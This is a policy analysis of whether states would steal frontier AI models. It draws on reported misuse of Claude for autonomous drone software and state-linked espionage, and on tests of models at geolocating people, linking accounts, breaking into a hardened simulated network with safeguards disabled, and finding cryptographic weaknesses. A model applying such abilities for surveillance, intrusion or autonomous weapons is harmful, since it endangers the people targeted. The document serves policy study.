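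In the Russian case, a small team set out to build a swarm of attack drones able to select targets and detonate without a human decision. The team wrote and tested its software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The design included a small language model on board each drone, and the team trained an image classifier on footage of fighting in Ukraine. Sceptics say armed forces need small, task-specific systems like these, and here a general-purpose model helped build them. The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any drone flew.

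Anthropic judged that the team were probably freelancers and not a Russian state body. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. They had ties to a regional university and claimed funding from the defence ministry and other state sources, which Anthropic could not verify. The case is therefore better evidence of what a few programmers can attempt than of what the Russian state wants. In all three cases the users had only rented access to Claude, so the cases show demand for the model's abilities more clearly than demand for its weights.

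These accounts depend on Anthropic's word, since outsiders cannot read the conversations. AsiaOne's news summary, *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026), presents the cases "as alleged by Anthropic". Anthropic also has a stake in how governments react. In the paper on its weapons tests, it urges democracies to protect their lead in chips and to think carefully about the risks of open-weight models. Such policies could hold back Chinese competitors such as Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3. But the cases also embarrass Anthropic, because they show that a researcher with apparent links to the Chinese military used its product to develop 12 versions of a targeting system. A company inventing stories to impress regulators would probably have chosen a more flattering one. Anthropic says it picked the most notable cases, so they do not show how common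 such use is.

### How much a state would gain

Anthropic's tests did not measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than with the best alternative. Nobody gave the same tasks to human engineers. Some of the tasks are problems that engineers solved years ago. Anthropic notes that on current Ukrainian drones, the operator selects the target and onboard software flies the last few hundred metres. The best model in the guidance test was therefore learning to do in easy conditions what an army already does in combat. Holder thinks a motivated attacker could have built a capable drone control system in 2022, because the field is "not that hard" and its methods are well documented. Holder had non-experts in mind, and a state that employs experts would have even less need of a model to explain how drones work.

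A state might still value the extra labour. Even large armed forces have a limited number of engineers, who have to revise software whenever the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage. A model that produces and tests a new version in hours could help them even if it gives them no new expertise. Anthropic expects states to benefit in this way, and small groups to gain expertise they never had.

Besides software, a weapons developer needs materials, factories and somewhere to test, and Anthropic expects these to remain important constraints for now. The group in Yemen, for example, used Claude in place of software engineers on a guided rocket, but its test launch appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong.

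Models are also starting to help design hardware. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and that the prototypes worked without any changes to their circuits. About a year earlier, the models Anthropic tested could not reliably lay out a circuit board. Someone still has to manufacture the parts, and weapons electronics, unlike these prototypes, may have to survive a launch or an enemy's jamming. These constraints matter less to a major power than to the group in Yemen, because a major power already has factories and test ranges. It may learn less from the model than a small group would, but it can do more with the software.

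Step 2 is therefore much weaker when applied to building weapons than to flying them. Armed forces need specialised systems, but a general-purpose model is still useful to them if it speeds up the work of making those systems. The speed-up might be small, and there is not yet enough evidence to rule that out.

For a state deciding whether to steal a model, the difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 matters more than either model's score, because Kimi K3 is free. Opus 5 was far ahead in the guidance test and when GPS failed, but Kimi K3 was much closer at dropping a weight on a moving target. Anthropic thinks a human partner with web access and real test flights could correct most of the weaker models' failures. If so, a state with good engineers would lose less by using Kimi K3 than the scores suggest. A better test would have professional engineers build and fly the same drone with Opus 5,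 with Kimi K3 and with no model.

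## What could a model do for an intelligence service's own work?

Intelligence services collect and interpret information, and leave most of the fighting to the armed forces. Their staff read documents, translate intercepted conversations, identify and locate people, break into computer networks and try to break codes. The limits on speed and power that keep large models off drones hardly matter for this work, so a spy agency could want a model that has little value on the battlefield.

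Intelligence agencies expect AI to matter. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform offensive and defensive cyber operations within months, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). China's top intelligence official has voiced similar concerns. These warnings don't show that the services plan to steal frontier models, but they make it unlikely that the services dismiss the models as mere chatbots.

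### Finding people

In the same study in which it tested drone software, Anthropic tested how well models do the work of a targeter, an intelligence officer who identifies people or facilities of interest and locates them. Anthropic argues that the expense of this work protects people more than secrecy does. Much revealing data is public, for sale or already in an agency's files, but nobody has time to search through it all. If that is right, cheap labour would help even a large agency with excellent analysts.

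One test consisted of 200 tasks built on social media posts. The model had to decide which accounts belonged to the same person and which people mattered to an investigation. The people were fictional members of protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, and a language model had written their posts. Anthropic's scoring combined the share of a model's claimed links that were correct with the share of the true links that it found, so a model would score badly if it simply linked every account to every other. Mythos Preview scored best at both linking accounts and classifying people.

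A typical task contained about 37,000 words. An analyst would need about two and a half hours to read them and much longer to analyse them, while Mythos Preview took an average of 11 minutes to produce its assessment. Just reading the material for a thousand such tasks would take one analyst more than a working year. A single copy of the model would complete the tasks in about eight days, and an agency could run many copies at once.

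These figures leave out the time needed to check the model's answers, which Anthropic did not measure. A false link could send surveillance officers after the wrong person, so an agency would have to check at least the links it meant to act on. The invented posts are also a weak substitute for real ones. Anthropic says their phrasing is repetitive and artificial, and it treats the scores as a way to compare models, not as a forecast of how they would do in a real investigation.

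In another test, which used real data, Anthropic asked models where people had taken 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without letting them search the web or see any stored location data. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km, meaning that half of its guesses were closer than that. Nobody gave the same photographs to people, so Anthropic took its human comparison from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. Players in the top 0.01% had a median error of 151 km. The tasks are similar, but the Flickr photographs were more varied than Street View scenes, which are all beside roads. The players could also look around and move through the scene, while the models had one still picture.

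An error of 37 km is impressive for a guess from a single photograph, but a circle of that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres, nearly three times the area of Greater London. Mythos Preview placed 24% of the photographs within one kilometre, which is close enough to start looking for a particular street. An analyst could miss some of the errors if they came with a plausible explanation. Mythos 5 correctly placed one pub in Cape Town, but two other models were misled by a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 chose Wellington, and Opus 5 eventually chose Melbourne.

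Models can also estimate where people live from what they write. Anthropic tested this on a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, taken from a 2010 research collection. Mythos Preview's median error was 20 km. The collection is old enough to have been in the models' training data, but none could locate users from their pseudonyms alone, so they had probably not memorised the answers. For 135 users, or 8%, at least one of the six models tested guessed within a kilometre of home. Most of the 135 had mentioned a specific place, such as a university building, and Anthropic attributes 23 of the correct answers mostly to luck.

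These abilities would be more useful to a security service that watches people in cities than to an artillery unit. Anthropic did not test whether models can find someone on a thinly populated battlefield in near real time. The main gain for an agency is that it could examine far more people than its analysts have time for, accurately enough to decide which ones deserve an analyst's attention.

### Breaking into networks

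Spies also want information that people don't post in public. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of tests on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated computer network. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model's task is to gain administrator control of the research department's systems. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design.

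Many earlier tests of this kind contained a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had none because AISI wanted to know whether a model could discover its own way in. The table gives the results for three general-purpose OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
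| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Progress had been quick. Claude Mythos Preview had only in April become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

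The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. Automated protection software ran on the network, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

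The lack of defenders matters especially for espionage, because a spy often wants to stay inside a network for months without anyone noticing, while a criminal may need only a few hours. Zero Energy did not test whether a model could stay hidden for that long. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human directing the model could all improve the results, and an intelligence service could supply all three.

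AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results are a better guide to what a thief could do after removing them than to what an ordinary customer could do. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000, a small sum for a national intelligence service, even if most real networks proved much harder.

On real software and hardware, models still fail often. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none in the "elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% in each of the three lower categories. The leading agencies presumably employ people who can do elite work, so a model like this would not replace their best staff. It could take over the more routine jobs and free those people for the hardest ones.

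This fits the British government's expectations. The NCSC wrote in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but "highly likely" to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Haigh was writing for defenders, but other countries' intelligence services can read the same result as a sign of what they could gain.

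### Breaking codes

Signals intelligence agencies, such as GCHQ and the American National Security Agency (NSA), intercept communications, but encryption prevents them from reading much of what they collect. Many encryption systems depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant but can take impossibly long to recover them from the product if they are large enough. Anyone who found a fast way to recover the primes could read messages protected by RSA without breaking into the sender's or receiver's computer.

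On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing one company's software would not remove them. They do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that use different mathematics and are meant to resist future quantum computers.

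The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography to protect national security systems, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

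It is still unclear how serious the weaknesses are. The companies have not said which systems are weak, and they are withholding their methods. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told organisations after a briefing to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, could be at risk. But the joint statement says that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that this strongly suggests no collapse of encryption is imminent.

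A weakness in encryption could pose little threat to the public and still be very useful to a spy agency. Suppose that exploiting it took $50 million of computing for each key. Few criminals would bother, but an agency might pay that much to read a rival government's diplomatic messages. Agencies can also store encrypted messages for years in the hope of reading them later. New standards protect future messages but not the copies an agency already holds. Agencies also have a defensive motive, since they need to know whether other countries can read their own government's messages.

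The sceptic's view also has some support here, since two companies made their discoveries separately and others might do the same. The joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing down legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A state with good mathematicians and a strong model of its own might not need to steal anything. A spy who wanted these particular weaknesses would do better to copy the researchers' notes than the model's weights. The weights would be more useful for finding new weaknesses, which is one reason a thief might value an unreleased model.

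### Two groups that used Claude for espionage

In its report on misuse, Anthropic describes a group it calls GTG-20006, which targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. It also says its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

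The group used AI at every stage, from building lists of targets to extracting and organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. Much of the operation ran automatically, and the human operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The group took emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also copied Russian and Ukrainian conversations from private messaging accounts, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

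The group was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-parts makers and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the product's design, components and suppliers. The spies stole a specialised military system, as step 2 would predict, but they ran the operation with a general-purpose model, so they had a use for both.

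A July 2026 Microsoft report on one of the group's methods gives some outside support to Anthropic's account of the intrusions, but the details of how the group used Claude come only from Anthropic.

A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, used Claude for intrusions and for gathering intelligence from public sources. It set up 13 agents that collected material on a schedule, even while the operators were away, from sources that included American military and government websites. Other software summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report, then sent the results to an online portal. Intelligence services have long employed people to read foreign publications, and a general-purpose model suits the job because the documents cover many subjects and come in many formats.

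It is less clear whom this group worked for. Anthropic calls the group's activity espionage and says the material it collected matched state intelligence priorities, but does not name a government customer. The operators probably lived in Changsha, in central China, and two were undergraduates. One of them was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations at a Chinese security company. They may have been contractors, or students who hoped to become contractors. They scouted foreign governments' networks, but Anthropic found that they concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims in China.

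Both cases show that general-purpose models are useful for espionage. But neither group used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so spies can evidently do a good deal with models below the frontier.

### Where a free model is nearly as good

Some of this work doesn't need a frontier model. In the account-linking test, the open-weight Kimi K3 performed about as well as the best models on the easy and medium tasks. It fell behind on the hard ones, where the evidence was noisier and the fictional people hid their identities more carefully. It classified people as well as Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did. The table compares how well the models found locations.

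| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs placed within 1 km | Written posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

For written posts, the gap in median error between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 is only about 6 km. Anthropic limited the models' web searches to protect the users' privacy, and suspects that unrestricted searching would have made both models more accurate and perhaps widened the gap. For photographs, Kimi K3's median error is ten times Mythos Preview's. But guesses within a kilometre are the most useful to an agency, and Kimi K3 made about 70% as many of those as Mythos Preview did. Free models are therefore closer to the frontier at finding people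 than the median errors suggest.

The evidence on intrusions is more mixed. Martin found that by September 2026 cyberattacks had not risen in step with the models' abilities. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones, and they exploited familiar weaknesses. The NCSC said their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

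But the NCSC was describing typical attackers, who can pick whichever organisation has neglected its security. An intelligence service often has to get into one particular ministry or company, however well it is defended. The difference between models could be decisive there, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and its successors succeeded every time. AISI did not include an open-weight model in that comparison, so it is unclear how far one would have got. The gap may be wider still for codebreaking, because the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported were found in tests of models that nobody outside the companies could download.

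## What do armed forces and intelligence services use in practice?

The tools that armed forces and intelligence services buy and keep using are better evidence of whether a state wants a model than tests, which show only what the model can do. In late 2026, American forces use general-purpose models widely, for work ranging from travel forms to target lists. Chinese military researchers have adapted such models to many tasks, though few of the results seem to have reached the troops. Small specialised systems still guide drones.

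Adoption is an imperfect guide to what a state values. A force may run a pilot only to find out whether a tool works, and publicity can make a new tool look more important than it is. IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications*, an overview from an Indian defence research institute, reports that the US Army had a new language model write the press release about the model. Staff may also use AI because their superiors encourage or require it. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes leaders who encourage staff to use the department's chatbots. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who rejects any work that staff have not run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn the skill.

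Adoption is stronger evidence that an agency wants a model when using the model involves risk or conflict. An agency that trusts a model with secrets, relies on it during an operation or fights its supplier over the terms of use probably wants it.

### Office work at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened a website called GenAI.mil in December 2025. It gives more than three million troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). All three models are allowed to handle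 sensitive but unclassified information.

The department expects staff to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, which all involve many documents. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms. In October the Pentagon also started a pilot in which AI helps manage the classification of sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

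GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of the people entitled to use it, but the count includes anyone who logged in once and never came back.

One official's complaint may be more informative than the total. The official pays for Claude at home and told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but the official's willingness to pay suggests that they find Claude useful for work. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents, connect other software to the models or use them inside an email inbox. Other users may have had more freedom, because in July the GenAI.mil team was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

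None of this weakens the sceptical argument much. Office software saves time in any large organisation, and no intelligence service would steal a frontier model to do routine paperwork such as travel forms.

### Intelligence, targeting and cyber operations

Classified work is harder for the sceptic to dismiss. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The most detailed public account is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. Neither side disputed the facts below.

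American intelligence agencies have also used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use these models for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 it then chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, and awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

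A contract that permits a use does not prove that it happened, but there is separate evidence of use in operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, complained in a March 2026 memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Both sides were therefore discussing a real use of Claude to support an operation. More specifically, US Central Command has used Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets. The military has also confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. "Advanced AI tools" could include specialised systems as well as language models.

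By September 2026 the Pentagon had replaced Claude in Maven with other companies' models. Michael told reporters that about 90% of all classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than either ChatGPT or Claude. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a strong incentive to praise the replacements. Still, the Pentagon replaced Claude with other general-purpose models rather than working without them.

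The NSA has wanted the most capable model it could get. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two unnamed sources in April who said the agency was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations. The sources did not make clear how the NSA was using the model, though most of the other organisations were looking for weaknesses in their own networks. In June, Ferreira's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) relayed a report that the agency was using Mythos for such operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

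Mythos was also used defensively. A US official said it found weaknesses in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Parts of the NSA lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). It is unclear how much access the agency has now.

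Much of the evidence about the NSA comes from unnamed sources, and the claim about attacks is less certain than the claim that the agency had the model. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was telling the courts at the time that Anthropic's products endangered national security. The NSA probably wouldn't have accepted the embarrassment of using one of those products unless it found it valuable.

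### The dispute over Claude

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account that the government did not contest, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had other suppliers. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could spy on or sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.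 Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it". But the order gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to stop. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed with Amodei how they might work together on Mythos.

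The courts have disagreed about the government's actions. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

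The government's reasons matter more to the question of demand than the result does. The appeals court's majority took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and make an important military operation fail. That could happen only if operations depend on models like Claude. In April the same court had called what the Pentagon was buying "vital AI technology". The government's lawyers may have exaggerated the danger to defend the ban, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of shutting down a model it had delivered. But neither side argued that Claude was too poor a tool to matter.

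The dispute also offers some support for the sceptic. The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven within months, which suggests that no single developer's model is indispensable, and a spy service might conclude that any one company's weights are worth less than they seem. However, all the named replacements come from other leading American developers. Michael said he worried that if the Pentagon relied on one supplier, that supplier's model might fall behind the frontier, so the Pentagon evidently cares about having the best models even if it doesn't mind who makes them.

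The Pentagon also wants control. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov or change the model once it was in place, so its two restrictions were only written terms. The Pentagon still found them unacceptable. Any government that wants this much control has a reason to prefer a model it can run without a developer's permission, and foreign governments cannot get Claude on the terms the Pentagon had.

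### Chinese forces and open-weight models

Chinese military researchers got that kind of control by downloading Llama, an American model whose weights Meta had published, even though Meta's licence banned military use. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reviews Chinese research based on the model.

Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese military's leading research body, used a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to make ChatBIT, which gathers intelligence from public sources and answers military questions. ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, a civilian chatbot also built on Llama, on two standard measures of translation and summary quality. It also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. The researchers considered ChatBIT ready for use, but a small civilian chatbot from 2023 is easy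 to beat, and a demonstration doesn't show that any analyst came to rely on ChatBIT.

Other projects were further from use. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in an air combat simulation to decide how to jam enemy radar. Llama chose the overall settings, and smaller AI agents made adjustments from moment to moment. The combination raised the simulation's jamming score by 25% to 31%. Researchers at NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker, studied using Llama 2 to make simulated troops behave more realistically in training exercises.

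IDSA also reports that in October 2024 a Chinese ordnance institute filed a patent for training a language model on intercepted communications, satellite imagery and reports from human sources, so that it could help at every stage of intelligence work. It adds that a team at a PLA university has used two Chinese commercial models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark, in simulations to predict what enemy commanders would do. Papers and patents like these show what researchers and officials find promising, but not what units have.

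The evidence of deployment concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Military hospitals and training programmes for soldiers reportedly use its models. IDSA suggests that the PLA chose these settings because mistakes there carry less risk than in combat. A DeepSeek model has also been demonstrated in the Xingji-P60, a self-driving military vehicle. IDSA repeats another commentator's bolder claim that the PLA is testing language models to cut the time between spotting a target and firing on it to a fraction of a second. A large model takes seconds to answer, so it could not do that alone.

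Outsiders can read Chinese journals and patents much more easily than they can find out what runs on the PLA's secret networks. The public record therefore probably includes many projects that were never used and omits some systems in daily use. Anthropic's report on misuse links the Academy of Military Sciences to a researcher who built targeting software with Claude. This case suggests that some of the work happens out of public view.

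According to Cheung, PLA experts want "lightweight" models that can run on edge devices at the front line. One example is Aiwu, a model designed for both crewed and uncrewed vehicles. This preference is consistent with the sceptic's point about speed and power. But a lightweight model may still be a general-purpose model that engineers have shrunk. One method Cheung describes for doing this is quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer digits.

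For headquarters, the same experts want large models that can help commanders plan missions, combine satellite data with cyber intelligence and intercepts, translate, and write propaganda. Police researchers in Yueqing, a city in eastern China, have studied how a Llama-based model could summarise incident reports and search social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records. A state that puts great effort into watching its own population could find that use as attractive as any military one.

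### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's drones are the best evidence for the sceptic's claim about specialised systems. The small onboard models that fly the last stretch to a target have to keep one object in view and steer towards it many times a second, even if jamming has cut the link to the operator. This task doesn't require language skills or knowledge of military doctrine.

Descriptions of these systems are sometimes misleading. IDSA describes the Skynode-S, a small computer that lets a drone lock on to a target and fly to it, as optimised for large language models, which could lead readers to think that these models already fly attack drones. The description is probably a mistake, because following an object in a video is a job for a small vision model.

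These small models are equally unsuited to most intelligence work. For example, a model that tracks tanks cannot translate an intercepted order or compare it with earlier reports.

### How the two kinds of system fit together

Armed forces mostly decide which system to use for a task by how quickly someone needs an answer and whether the task involves language. The table shows what each system is used for and how far along it is.

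| Task | System | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon office work | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | Wide use |
| Organising intelligence and ranking targets | General-purpose models inside Maven | Used in operations |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses in networks | Claude Mythos at the NSA | Use reported by unnamed sources |
| Chinese military hospitals and training | DeepSeek models | Reported use |
| Chinese open-source intelligence | ChatBIT, adapted from Llama | Research and demonstrations |
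| Radar jamming | Llama 2 with smaller AI agents | Simulation |
| Final approach of a drone | Small onboard vision models | Wide use in Ukraine |

In several cases, specialised and general-purpose systems work together. Project Maven began as specialised software for analysing drone footage, and the Pentagon later added general-purpose models. A vision model can find a vehicle in a video, and a language model can then compare the sighting with written reports and help staff decide what to look at first. AVIC's jamming experiment divided the work similarly, with the large model making the slower decisions. An armed force that buys more drones with onboard vision may therefore want more from its language models, because there will be more sightings to interpret.

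Armed forces mainly choose between frontier models and smaller or older general-purpose models that they have adapted. IDSA found that every military use it examined relied on a language model from a civilian company. It argues that armed forces cannot afford to develop their own from scratch, and that the US military learned this from two earlier Pentagon chatbots, CamoGPT and NIPRGPT. The Pentagon now buys frontier models for most purposes, although the US Army is also working with EdgeRunner on a smaller model that runs without a network. Chinese researchers have relied mainly on models they could download or get from Chinese companies. They may have chosen these models because they were good enough, or because the researchers could not run an American frontier model on their own computers.

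## How do states choose which technologies to steal?

Step 1 of the sceptical argument is that states steal technology for military or intelligence purposes. Most of the historical evidence is against this. East Germany stole a great deal for civilian industry and, by American accounts, so has China, although other states have concentrated on military and political secrets. If states also steal for civilian purposes, a general-purpose model could be worth stealing even if no soldier or spy ever used it.

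### Where the list of targets comes from

A spy service usually works from a list of things that other people want. The clearest example is the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, because a database of what its foreign informants sent home survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) explain in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* that state-owned companies sent the Stasi wish-lists of Western technology. In November 1986, for example, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The Stasi gave his request a number that identified the company and the year in which to fulfill it. The computer maker Robotron also ordered information on the chip. In 1988 two informants delivered chip technology and manufacturing information.

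Political leaders set the broader priorities. In the 1970s East Germany's leadership decided the country should become a world leader in computing, and put money into making microchips and infiltrating companies such as IBM and Siemens. As Western countries tightened their embargo on selling advanced technology to the communist bloc, East Germany relied more on espionage to keep up. American limits on the sale of AI chips to China could create a similar motive today, though a state short of chips would also have less hardware to run a stolen model on.

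The Stasi's informants sent 189,725 items of scientific and technical information between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson could link 151,627 of them to at least one of 16 industrial sectors. About two-thirds of these concerned computers, electronics and office machines, and 22% concerned chemicals. We can't tell from these figures how much of the effort was military, because the 16 sectors leave out the armed forces and aerospace, and "military technology" was among the most common keywords in the database. Microchips also have both military and civilian uses. But the Stasi also looked for ways to save energy and improve farming, which are hard to explain as military needs.

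Western services in East Germany concentrated on political and military secrets, which is closer to what step 1 predicts. They had much less to learn from East German industry, so what a state steals may depend on what it lacks as well as what its army needs.

In China the military and civilian motives are hard to separate. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a paper by the American research organisation MITRE, describes the PLA's strategy as "absorptive", meaning that it spends most of its technical effort on using inventions from elsewhere. It buys and reverse-engineers foreign systems, and steals intellectual property. China's policy of military-civil fusion also blends defence and commercial interests, so the government might acquire a promising civilian technology before anyone has found a military use for it.

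*America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, cites a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. The essay gives the example of Sinovel, a Chinese company that stole wind-turbine software from American Superconductor in 2011 and later sold turbines containing it in the United States. Sinovel was serving its own business, so the case is weak evidence of what an intelligence service would want. The essay also describes the 2004 hack of Nortel, then Canada's largest technology company, in which Chinese hackers took patents and know-how. Telephone networks interest both spies and businesses, so either motive could explain that theft.

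### What earlier thieves gained

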